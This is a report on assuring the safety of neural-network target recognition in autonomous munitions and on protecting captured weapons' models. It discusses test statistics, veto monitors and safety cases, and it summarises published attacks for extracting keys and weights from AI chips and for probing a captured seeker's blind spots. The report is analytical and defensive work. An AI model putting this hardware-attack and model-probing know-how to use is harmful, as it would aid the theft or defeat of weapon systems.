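For software at index 1, American guidance calls for code-level tests such as modified condition/decision coverage. Testers list every decision in the program, for example "label the aircraft hostile if it is fast and does not answer the radio", and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In a rule-based program, this makes them test every rule. But the code that runs a neural network contains hardly any decisions. It does much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so testers can run nearly all of it with a handful of pictures without learning how the network handles buses on muddy roads.

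Testers can't try every input either. Each of the 1,228,800 numbers in a picture has 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures is nearly three million digits long. The Navy's ordnance safety office funded a study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), which concluded that a programme would probably be unable to complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function.

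Analysing requirements runs into a different problem, because a task such as "recognise a tank" cannot be fully specified. An engineer can specify that a fuze must not arm within 100 metres of the launcher, and a tester can check it. A list of features for recognising a tank might start with tracks, a turret and a gun, but someone would then have to decide about a burnt-out hull, a self-propelled howitzer, a tank under a net with only its barrel showing, and endless other cases. In practice, the labelled pictures serve as the specification, so any case they leave out is also missing from the requirement.

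A programme can write a statistical requirement instead, such as "label no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as a tank". Testers can check this only after someone has decided which vehicles, roads and weather count. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants policy offices and engineers to work out together how to turn the department's broad AI principles into performance parameters that testers can assess. The muddy-bus problem would remain unless those parameters specified mud.

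Errors also cluster on rare kinds of pictures, because training reduces the average loss over all the pictures and mistakes on a rare kind add little to it. If 20 of 100,000 training pictures show buses on mud, a network that gets all 20 wrong can still label 99.98% correctly. Every munition of the type carries the same weights, so wet weather that turns the ground to mud makes the whole stock less safe at once, whereas random valve faults affect munitions one at a time.

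### Sixty-two gaps and an unfinished revision

The Air Force's materiel command drafted MIL-STD-882F, a successor to the standard, in January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk giving personal views, quotes the draft's cover letter. The letter said that software hazard analysis had always assumed deterministic software, and called the 2012 standard's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The drafters had started, but not finished, an AI criticality index to accompany the software one.

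A network with fixed weights will normally give the same label to the same picture every time, so the complaint that such networks are not deterministic is slightly inaccurate. The problem is that nobody can predict what the label will be.

In February 2021 the department decided to set up a working group on MIL-STD-882E, and approved its charter that September. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it, or replacing it with a civilian one. A technical team led by the Air Force and Navy compiled the 62 gaps, gave each a priority and an outline fix, and scheduled six review meetings for August to October 2024. DeLuca and Vega give the total but do not list the gaps, so their presentation does not show how many concern machine learning. Some probably do, since Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing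 from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, lists AI among the topics for revision F.

In October 2024, the working group was still preparing to ask civilian standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a suitable standard. If the department kept its own standard, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then plan a revision G.

No revision F was publicly known in early December 2026. The Air Force still cited revision E in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, and *System Safety Engineering*, a web page of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, lists the update as work in progress. A programme office that wants AI-specific safety tasks must therefore write them into the contract, and it can draw on guidance that the services and the Pentagon have produced in the meantime.

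### What the guidance tells engineers to do

The Pentagon's 2021 guide for unmanned systems is the broadest of these texts. The Department of Defense judges in it that level-of-rigor tasks and testing are enough for now, but expects the analysis techniques behind those tasks to fall short as autonomous functions grow more complex. The department also warns that unfinished tasks could make the software, and then the whole system, impossible to certify.

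Its most specific instructions are for machines that keep learning after delivery. Designers should isolate the learning function so that an operator can switch it off, and no newly learned behaviour should affect a safety function until someone has validated it. Otherwise the test results no longer apply to the machine in use, and two drones that were identical at delivery may behave differently a month later. These rules are sensible, but they don't address the errors in the munition's network, which stopped learning before delivery.

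The Navy's work goes further into training data. Nagy and Sivapragasam built their analysis around a fictional system in which two robots carry packages across a city and hand them to one particular person, whom a neural network recognises from the side. Delivery to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. The packages are hazardous and the robots steer by a "seeker", so it is easy to read the example as a weapon. The study tells safety engineers to take these steps for each safety-significant function:

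- Find out whether the function depends on approximated data, such as simulated pictures, or on a sample of a larger population. Either one marks it for special scrutiny, whatever the supplier calls it.
- Ask whether conventional code could do the job. If the developers insist on a deep network, ask whether they have enough data to train one and whether they considered simpler methods.
- Justify the function's autonomy in writing, and explain why a person or a conventional device can't check its output. If nothing can check it, record its expected success rate, the origin of the training data, and whether outsiders will review both.
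- Work out what corrupted messages from other parts of the system would do to the network, and whether the training data included such corruption.
- Compare the way the training data reached the developers with the way data will reach the deployed system, for example from one camera or from several sensors.

The Navy project concluded that the existing method of identifying dangerous functions needed no change, because a wrong label is equally severe whether a rule or a network produced it. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue for a specialised safety process for AI components. The two views differ little in practice, since the Navy project went on to produce 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing.

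Nagy and Sivapragasam mainly advise lowering the autonomy of the learned function. For a Catastrophic hazard, moving the function to control category 3 removes the requirement for a code analysis that nobody can usefully do. This is good engineering if the programme adds a real independent check, but not if it only adds a "confirm" button.

The Army's aviation and missile safety office recommends system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Mutuel describes four steps:

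1. Ask the people with a stake in the system, including non-combatants, what losses they want to avoid, and identify the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which people and programs send commands and which feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous if it never came, if it came at all, if it came too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
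4. Work out what could bring each dangerous command about.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits learned components because it can identify hazards that arise without a component failure. For example, a network trained on muddy tanks could mistake a bus for a tank and trigger an attack command even if the camera and processor are working. When the office applied STPA to a family of future Army aircraft and the drones they launch, it found missing interfaces and obtained new test cases. Mutuel still calls STPA an incomplete solution. Engineers can use it to establish that a strike on a bus is possible and roughly how it would happen, but not how often.

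### How much a clean test record proves

For the frequency, engineers depend on trials. Suppose the munition has an unknown probability p of a wrongful attack in each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Any higher failure rate would make the record less likely still. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

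n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A record of 300 clean trials therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 1,000, where the standard's example band for "Remote" begins, takes about 3,000 clean trials. A claim of "Improbable", which means below 1 in a million, takes about 3 million, or more than five and a half years of testing at one trial a minute, day and night.

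Those figures assume no failures at all. A test plan that tolerates a few needs more trials.

| Failures the test plan allows | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 | about 4,700 | about 4.7 million |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 6.3 million |

If engineers retrain the network after a failure, its weights change, and the earlier trials without failures become much weaker evidence that it is safe.

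The same arithmetic applies to a mechanical fuze. But a fuze designer also has drawings, material tests and decades of records for similar springs, and a reviewer of ordinary software has the code. This evidence lets engineers argue for a lower failure rate than the trials alone could establish. For a learned component, they have to rely mostly on the trials.

Using recorded video to increase the number of trials can break the assumption that they are independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second collects 3,000 pictures in 100 seconds. If they show 60 vehicles, 50 times each, and the network recognises each vehicle in either all 50 pictures or none, the programme has only 60 trials. The upper bound is then about 5%, not 0.1%. Simulators can supply millions of separate scenes, but the bound holds in the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements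 when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, names unrealistic background noise in synthetic training data as a main cause of poor performance after deployment. Unrealistic test scenes would presumably hide the same weakness.

### When the battlefield differs from the trials

The more serious assumption is that the trials are representative. A failure rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

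p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ

Each q is the share of vehicles met in one condition, and each p on the right is the error rate in that condition. Suppose the network mislabels 5% of buses on muddy roads and 0.01% of all other vehicles. At a desert test range where buses on muddy roads are 1 in 1,000 of the vehicles, the overall error rate is about 0.015%, and the munition has a 64% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. In another country's rainy season, buses on muddy roads make up a fifth of the traffic. The same munition, unmodified, then has an error rate of about 1%, ten times the limit that the trials seemed to prove.

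Testers can run separate trials for each combination of conditions, but only for the conditions they anticipate. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three times of day and ten types of vehicle make 600 combinations, so 3,000 trials of each would total 1.8 million.

An enemy who adapts can make the network fail more often than it did in trials. He may move troops in buses or weld cages over his tanks, as both sides have done in Ukraine, which makes them look different from the training images. He can do this without understanding neural networks, and patterns designed to deceive the model can raise the error rate further. The average error rate from the trials then means very little. The relevant figure is closer to the error rate in the worst conditions the enemy can create, and random trials are a poor way to find those conditions. Separate teams that try to defeat the weapon are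 better at finding them, but their results don't provide a confidence bound on the error rate.

### Demanding better data

Most of the official remedies begin with the training data. Nagy calls confidence in the data the "Achilles heel" of anyone buying an AI-based system, and found no official guidance on how much data is enough or how good it has to be. The paper proposes that contracts require an AI Development Plan made up of five documents, covering the justification for using AI, best practices, measurements, readiness for testing, and classes with missing or sparse data. The last document would record, for example, that the developers have only 20 pictures of buses on mud.

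Green describes a similar shift in hazard analysis, in which engineers would treat the data set as a component that can fail. They would check it for wrong labels, missing scenarios and corrupted files, much as they check a circuit for parts that might burn out.

The Army has tried to put numbers on data quality. Werner (2023), in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI*, describes a six-month contract phase in which two vendors worked on measures for armaments. Example products included six measures of a data set:

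- consistent ways of recording the same thing
- few missing values
- accurate recorded features
- accurate labels
- few duplicates
- a balance between the classes

The muddy-tank data could score perfectly on all six measures. Its pictures may be sharp, correctly labelled, unique and evenly divided between tanks, lorries and buses, even though nearly every tank stands on mud. None of the measures compares the data with the place where soldiers will use the weapon. Werner calls elsewhere for a check on the diversity and distribution of data sets, which is the most important check here.

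The same project produced a safety score that weights each kind of right and wrong answer separately. Suppose two networks each examine 100 tanks and 900 civilian vehicles. Network A misses 5 tanks and labels 5 civilian vehicles as tanks, so it is 99% accurate. Network B misses 20 tanks but labels only one civilian vehicle as a tank, so it is 97.9% accurate. If a missed tank counts as 1 penalty point and a civilian vehicle labelled as a tank counts as 50, A has 255 points and B has 70, so B is safer on this measure despite being less accurate. Someone has to choose these weights, and the choice is a judgement about lives and military need that cannot be derived from data.

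### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another remedy is software that detects when a picture is unlike its training data and holds fire. Green's slides list a version of this called metacognition, in which the system detects its own uncertainty and alerts an operator.

The simplest detector rejects any picture for which the top score is low. This catches some doubtful cases, but a network can also give a high score to a picture unlike anything in its training data. Most classifiers scale their scores to add up to one, so a network with outputs only for tanks, lorries and buses must split the total among those three even if the picture shows a combine harvester. A better detector measures how far the numbers inside the network, just before the final scores, lie from those that the training pictures produced. Engineers can also train several networks separately and reject any picture for which they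 give different answers.

All these methods need a threshold, which leads to both missed detections and false alarms. For example, a detector might catch 90% of unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly reject 5% of familiar ones. If 100 out of 10,000 vehicles are unfamiliar, it catches 90 of them, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms. About 85% of its alarms are then false, and an operator who deals with them all day may well start to dismiss them without checking.

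The bus example shows a more basic limitation of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because mud and buses are both familiar to this network. The network may convert the picture into numbers close to those for training pictures of tanks, which is why it gives the wrong label. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful against snow, smoke or a new type of vehicle, but much less useful against a false lesson that the network learned thoroughly.

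### A simple monitor with a veto

The deterministic checkpoints in the Pentagon's unmanned-systems guide take a different approach, which leaves the network unchanged. The guide models them on ASTM F3269-17, a standard for limiting the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. A complex function that nobody can fully verify outputs a proposed action, and a simple monitor compares that action with fixed limits. If the action would break a limit, a conventional recovery program takes over and puts the aircraft into a safe state. Engineers verify the monitor and the recovery program by the usual methods and don't need to understand the complex function.

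The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works similarly, with the pilot as the complex function. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. This works because "do not fly into the ground" is easy to turn into a calculation. It is harder to do this for "do not attack a bus", because a monitor that could reliably distinguish buses from tanks would itself have to recognise objects, and would probably need a second network.

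Cruder rules can still help. A main battle tank with its gun forward is about 10 metres long, and a standard city bus is about 12. A monitor that measured length with a laser could block any attack on a vehicle longer than 11 metres. This would protect standard city buses but not minibuses.

The statistical appeal of a veto is considerable. A wrongful attack now needs two failures:

P(attack on a bus) = P(wrong label) × P(monitor fails to block it, given a wrong label)

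If each factor is 1 in 1,000, the combined rate is 1 in a million. About 6,000 clean trials could show this instead of 3 million, but measuring the second factor directly requires about 3,000 of them to be cases in which the network gave a wrong label. At one error per 1,000 vehicles, engineers would have to examine about 3 million vehicles to collect those cases. They can instead give the monitor 3,000 ordinary buses falsely labeled "tank", but the buses that fool the network may also fool the monitor. If fog or dust defeats the monitor in a tenth of the cases where the network is wrong, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000.

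The Pentagon does not appear to have published error rates for monitors or detectors of unfamiliar inputs on its weapons, so the public case for both relies more on engineering arguments than on results.

### Safety cases

The British Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, expects contractors to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Whereas a programme using the American method looks up an index and carries out the tasks that go with it, a developer following the British standard has to explain why the evidence is enough for the particular weapon, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument.

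The top claim for the munition might be that it is acceptably unlikely to attack a civilian vehicle in a named valley in the dry season. The claims below it would be that the network's error rate is under 1 in 1,000 in those conditions, that the monitor blocks attacks outside the valley, and that commanders will not use the weapon after rain. Each claim rests on test results, analysis or written orders. This layout makes it easy to find the weak point, which is that someone has to defend the claim that the test vehicles resembled the valley's traffic.

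The best-known method for building such an argument for machine learning is AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021. In its six stages, developers define the component's role in the wider system, derive its safety requirements, and then gather evidence on the model's data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, they must show that the data are complete, accurate and balanced, and that they are relevant to the intended operating conditions, a criterion missing from the Army's six measures.

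Werner argues that the Army already has something similar. Before a weapon reaches soldiers, a review board collects certificates and assessments showing that it is safe, suitable and supportable. Werner regards this process as an assurance case (a broader term for the same kind of argument) for the department's AI principles. That seems generous, because certificates are evidence, and a safety case also needs the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For a learned component, most of the doubt is about that reasoning.

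A safety case can also be poorly prepared. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must already be safe. People assessing a neural network may likewise assume it is safe because its accuracy score is high.

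### Operational limits as the main safeguard

None of these remedies gives much assurance about how a network will behave in an arbitrary place, so some engineers and officials put more weight on restricting where, when and for what purpose a weapon may operate. The Pentagon's guide recommends limits on how long an autonomous function may run, the space it may act in, and how far it may control the vehicle's movements. Where no operator can authorise or supervise the function, the guide advises considering automatic checkpoints to enforce the limits. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to keep engagements within the time and area that commanders intended.

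Limits reduce exposure. If the chance of mislabelling a civilian vehicle is p and the munition examines N of them before it finds a tank, the chance of a wrongful attack is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1 in 1,000, a ten-minute search of a desert road with two civilian vehicles on it carries a risk of about 0.2%. An hour over a town with 400 vehicles carries a risk of about 33%. The network is the same in both cases, and retraining it could not easily change the risk as much as changing the mission does.

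Limits have other advantages. Ordinary code can enforce a boundary and a timer, and engineers can verify it with methods they already trust. Commanders understand a line on a map better than a confidence score. A narrow set of conditions also makes representative trials possible, since a service can afford 3,000 trials in one valley in the dry season but not 1.8 million everywhere. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a 2026 opinion piece by a former AI chief of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, similarly calls on the department to approve models for specific, statistically tested uses rather than declare them safe for government in general. The Pentagon's guide would also let commanders switch autonomous functions on and off after deployment without reprogramming, so a service could begin with tight limits and loosen them as evidence came in.

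However, a boundary does not protect a bus that is inside it. Conditions there can change within an hour, when rain falls or refugees take a new road, and the munition will not detect that its safety case no longer applies. The limits also depend on things that can fail, such as satellite navigation, which an enemy will try to jam, and intelligence about who is in the area. And armed services buy autonomous weapons largely for situations in which they can't inspect the ground first. According to the targeting doctrine that NDTV reported on in June 2026, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Under that pressure, commanders may start to treat safety requirements as settings they can widen when a battle is going badly.

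On balance, limits on the weapon's use should be the main safeguard where the area holds few civilians and someone can confirm that shortly before launch, as with a missile defence gun at sea or a munition sent against an isolated radar. They work there because they leave the network few chances to make a fatal mistake. In a town, limits strict enough to do that would make the weapon useless, so the programme still has to prove that the network itself can tell a bus from a tank.

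## Anti-tamper: protecting a captured weapon and its model

Suppose the munition from the valley finds no tank, runs out of battery and glides into a field behind enemy lines. Its warhead does not explode, and the next day an enemy engineer has the camera, the processor and the stored network on a workbench. Armed forces lose weapons this way in every war. They also lose them to theft and sell them to governments that may take them apart.

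Anti-tamper measures are meant for these cases. The main US policy on them is Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015). The measures should make it harder for an adversary to develop countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the weapon. In practice, the aim is usually delay, because a captor with a good laboratory and several years will probably get past any protection that fits inside a small munition. The protection has worked if, for example, defeating it takes four years and the department replaces the seeker after three.

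### Deciding what to protect

The process starts with identifying critical program information, the parts of a weapon that give US forces a technical advantage and whose loss would undermine it. Department of Defense Instruction 5200.39, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), governs how programmes do this. In the munition, the wings, motor and battery might be commercial products, and the labelling network might be the only part worth protecting. The anti-tamper directive does not mention machine learning, so the programme has to decide whether a file of weights is critical. It should treat the weights as critical if the network makes this munition better than its rivals. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* explains that the programme manager approves the list first, then the official who decides whether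 the programme may enter its next phase.

Engineers then judge the exposure of each item and the consequence of losing it. If the same network runs on a server in Virginia and in the munition, losing either copy has the same consequence, but the copy in the munition is far more exposed. Instruction 5000.83, the Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2020), lists battlefield loss and exports as openings for reverse engineering (working out a design by taking the product apart). Engineers must plan anti-tamper features, where appropriate, for technology that leaves US control. The Department of Defense (2015) adds the assessed threat as a third factor and wants equivalent protection for the same technology in different programmes.

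The department publishes no scale of protection levels. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reports that the Air Force, which manages anti-tamper for all the services, was drafting classified guidelines on the subject in 2007. The public rule is only that protections should be cost-effective and include anti-tamper "when warranted". The programme records its choice in an anti-tamper plan, which covers the critical items, the protection they need, the measures chosen, how evaluators will test them and how cryptographic keys will be managed.

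People outside the programme then evaluate the result. The National Security Agency confirms that the encryption is strong enough for the required level of anti-tamper protection. Before any export, the Air Force confirms that the weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements. The directive also covers weapons that a service buys to meet an urgent need, although engineers may adjust the countermeasures to the urgency.

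### Two losses and a slow start

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew had little training in emergency destruction. They attacked the equipment with an axe and poured hot coffee into computers, but could not destroy everything before the Chinese boarded. China returned the aircraft in pieces three months later.

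In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone, nearly intact. Iranian officials claimed to have taken over its navigation, while US officials blamed a malfunction. The drone had no crew aboard to destroy its electronics, so only automatic measures could have protected them. Iran later displayed what it called a copy and broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory.

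The department had asked the services to use anti-tamper techniques in 1999, two years before the EP-3 landed on Hainan, but many programmes struggled to do so. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) found that deciding which technologies were critical was subjective and that no organisation could see across all programmes. Four years later, GAO interviewed officials from 14 programme offices and found much the same problems:

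- The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies as critical program information. The Navy included software but put hardware in a separate category.
- One Air Force office tried various approaches over two years to produce its list of critical information.
- Programmes received intelligence reports that contradicted each other, typically about which countries could reverse-engineer a weapon.
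- Of five offices with experience in choosing protections, four had difficulty judging how much was enough.

One office treated anti-tamper as interchangeable with the rules on protecting information systems. The two overlap, but a password on a maintenance port does not stop an engineer from examining the hardware under a microscope. Differences between services also matter, because if two missiles contain the same seeker and only one programme protects it, the enemy can study the unprotected one.

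Policy has improved since then. The department began training programme managers on anti-tamper guidelines in 2009, according to *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*. The 2015 directive replaced two memorandums and gave the whole department a formal policy, and the Department of Defense (2022) published a guidebook on applying Instruction 5000.83. GAO has also called on the anti-tamper programme to measure how effective and timely its processes are. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, shows that the anti-tamper directive was last changed in December 2020, before most of the research on extracting networks from AI chips.

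### Secure boot and encrypted weights

The munition's first layer of protection is secure boot, which stops the processor from running software that the developer has not approved. When the power comes on, a small program in permanent memory computes a digest of the next program, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and checks the developer's digital signature on that digest. Each approved program then checks the next, up to the file that holds the network. If the captor retrains the network to attack American vehicles, the signature no longer matches and the munition does not start.

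Secure boot protects software from alteration but does not conceal it, and it depends on the first program the chip runs having no mistakes. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up program of Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip used in games consoles and in some Jetson modules, small computers that run AI in robots and drones. Anyone with physical access could use the flaw to run unapproved software. Nvidia could not repair the chips it had already sold, because the start-up program is stored in memory that cannot be rewritten.

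The developer encrypts the file of weights to stop a captor from reading the network. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess, so a captor will look for the key itself or for a copy of the weights that the munition has already decrypted. The munition has to decrypt the weights to use them, because no practical method runs a network on encrypted weights fast enough for a seeker. While the munition is labelling vehicles, the decrypted weights are normally in its memory chips.

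Memory chips hold their contents for a short time after losing power. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier "cold boot" attack that exploited this on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in AI processor. The attackers recovered the model's weights but not the type of each layer.

Designers can respond by encrypting the memory too. Some server processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that encrypts everything it writes to memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. In September and October 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks on such environments in Intel and AMD processors. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail, both from teams that included Georgia Tech and Purdue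 University, needed equipment costing less than $1,000, and TEE.fail worked on the newest type of server memory. The researchers used these two attacks to extract secret keys with which a processor proves that it is genuine.

The attacks exploited a trade-off the chip makers had made for speed. When the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can learn from repetitions. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the protection to withstand physical attacks of this kind. These are server chips, and the results do not carry over directly to the processors in drones, but the attacks require physical possession of the machine, which someone who captures a drone has.

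### Where to keep the key

With encryption, the developer has to hide a 32-byte key instead of a large file. Many processors store the key in fuses, tiny elements that the developer programs once and nobody can reset. Fuses keep the key without power while the munition is in storage, but this leaves the key physically present for a captor to find. In January 2025 the British computer maker Raspberry Pi published the results of a contest to extract a secret from this type of one-time memory in its RP2350 chip. Several teams succeeded, one by imaging the memory cells with an ion beam.

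A physically unclonable function lets a chip regenerate its key each time it starts instead of storing it. When some memory cells receive power, each settles at 0 or 1 depending on microscopic manufacturing differences. The pattern is different in every chip but nearly the same each time a given chip starts, so the processor can derive the key from it. An attacker who photographs the chip's circuits while the power is off will not find the key there.

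"Nearly the same" is a problem, however, because a key with one wrong bit is useless. Suppose each cell has a 5% chance of settling the wrong way. The chance that 256 cells all settle correctly is

0.95²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.000002

so designers add error correction. In a simple scheme, the chip uses 15 cells for each bit of the key and takes a majority vote. A bit is then wrong only if at least eight of its 15 cells are wrong, and the whole key fails in about 1 start in 21,000. If extreme cold raises the error rate per cell to 15%, the key fails in about 1 start in 7. Practical designs use better codes, but a munition still needs trials across its whole temperature range, because every failed key is a dud.

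Once the munition is running, a key derived from cells is in the processor, just like one read from fuses. Any weapon that can start by itself contains everything needed to decrypt its own network. The crew can avoid this by loading the key shortly before launch into memory that loses its contents without power. The key then disappears when the battery runs out in the field, and munitions stolen from a depot contain no key. But crews must receive, guard and load keys under fire, and a momentary loss of power in flight would disable the seeker.

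### Tamper sensors and zeroisation

A captor who wants to probe the electronics must first open the case. Tamper sensors can detect this with a mesh of fine wires that breaks when someone drills through it, a light detector inside the dark housing, or circuits that register abnormal temperatures and voltages. A triggered sensor starts zeroisation, the deliberate erasure of keys, software or data. In some designs, this also erases records that an accident investigator would want. Erasing the key is usually enough, because the encrypted weights are unreadable without it and overwriting its 32 bytes takes far less than a second.

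Active sensors need power, and the munition's battery is empty. A separate cell can power them, but it adds weight and cost, works poorly in the cold and may not last through ten years of storage. Once the cell is flat, the captor can open the case without triggering the sensors. In 2018, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC and their partners proposed a protective cover that needs no battery. Its electrical properties vary from one cover to the next, and the device derives its key from them. Drilling changes those properties, so the device cannot reconstruct the key the next time it starts. The cover must still tolerate ageing and temperature changes, which limits how sensitive to damage it can be.

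Sensitive sensors also destroy working weapons. Suppose rough handling, lightning or a careless technician falsely triggers 0.5% of munitions a year. After ten years the share that still work is

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95%

so a stock of 2,000 has lost about 98. Less sensitive sensors would save most of these but might miss a patient captor. A false trigger in flight is more dangerous, since the munition loses its network while it is moving and perhaps armed. That event belongs in the hazard log, and the response, such as disarming the warhead and gliding to an empty area, has to work without the network.

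### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

A chip can also leak information when an attacker can't read its memory directly. The current in a processor and the weak electromagnetic field around it both vary with the numbers the processor handles. With enough measurements, an attacker can infer some of those numbers. Researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

The structure of a network, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, has proved fairly easy to recover. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, could easily distinguish 15 popular structures running on a Jetson Nano by the device's emissions. Kurian and colleagues recovered the layer settings of large networks on Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices, with 99.91% accuracy, and their method also works on structures the attacker has not seen. *Side-Channel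 Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) reports an attack on a reconfigurable chip that fully recovered the accelerator's hardware settings in 421 milliseconds, excluding training time, by averaging four measurements. A weapon developer should assume that a captor will learn the structure, which is often a standard published design.

Recovering weights is much harder. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, on two Jetson modules.

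| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Weights and other parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Measurements required | up to 20 million | up to 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The standard version of this network has about 5.3 million parameters. If each takes six minutes to recover, one computer would need about 60 years to recover them all, and a thousand computers about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues therefore considered a full extraction beyond their own resources but within those of a state. Their estimate assumes that deeper layers require no more measurements than the first ones.

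*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that assumption. The researchers, three of whom had also worked on *BarraCUDA*, simulated attacks on complete trained networks under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise, and counted the measurements needed to make a copy as accurate as the original. An eight-layer network took 5,000 measurements and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. An attack on AES, a standard cipher, took fewer than ten.

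Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, a cipher scrambles its data more at every step, whereas a classifier gradually discards detail, so its deeper layers handle less varied numbers and reveal less. Second, rounding hides small weights. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, the numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart. If a running total is 8, adding a product of either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so measuring the total cannot show which of the two weights the network contains.

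With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer took more than ten million measurements. Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from a small device. *Guess My Weight* (2026), published a month earlier, mainly presents a method for recovering a single 32-bit weight. The simulation cannot rule out better methods, but side channels currently look like a poor way to steal a large network exactly.

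A captor with the munition on a bench would do better to look for the key or for unencrypted weights in memory than to try a side-channel attack. The side-channel results therefore don't justify leaving weights unencrypted. They do support loading the key at launch, because these attacks require a device that runs the network many thousands or millions of times, and a munition without its key cannot run it at all. *BarraCUDA* suggests shielding the chip, shuffling the order of its multiplications and masking the data, but warns that countermeasures can slow the processor, which matters in a seeker.

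### Evidence from captured drones

The clearest public cases of captured AI hardware come from the war in Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, from the same family as the Orin Nano in *BarraCUDA*. Ukrainian specialists had already found an older Jetson module in the Lancet, another Russian attack drone.

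Jetson Orin modules support secure boot and encrypted storage, but the buyer has to create the keys and program the fuses. The public findings are mostly parts lists and descriptions of behaviour, and they do not show whether Russian developers took those steps or whether Ukraine recovered any of the networks.

A captor can learn about a weapon from its parts even if the model's weights are encrypted. A processor's speed and memory limit the size of the network it can run. A drone with only a daylight camera will struggle at night. The V2U navigates largely by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, so jamming satellite signals will not reliably stop it, but fog or fresh snow might. Serial numbers can also help investigators trace suppliers.

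### What a captor gains

The most obvious benefit to a captor is the ability to copy the weapon. Countries do copy captured drones, and the American LUCAS attack drone is modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Copying the munition's network has limited value, though, because it recognises the captor's own tanks, and he already has better pictures of those than the Americans do. He would have to retrain it to attack American tanks, although starting from a good network would save him work.

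The model's blind spots are more useful to a captor. If he can get the seeker to run, he can find them without the weights by showing it pictures and recording the labels. At 30 pictures a second, he can test about 2.6 million a day, far more than the 3,000 trials behind the developers' safety claim, so he may soon know the munition's weaknesses better than its owners do. He would probably discover that this network is more likely to label a vehicle a tank when it is muddy, and that it sometimes misses tanks on clean concrete.

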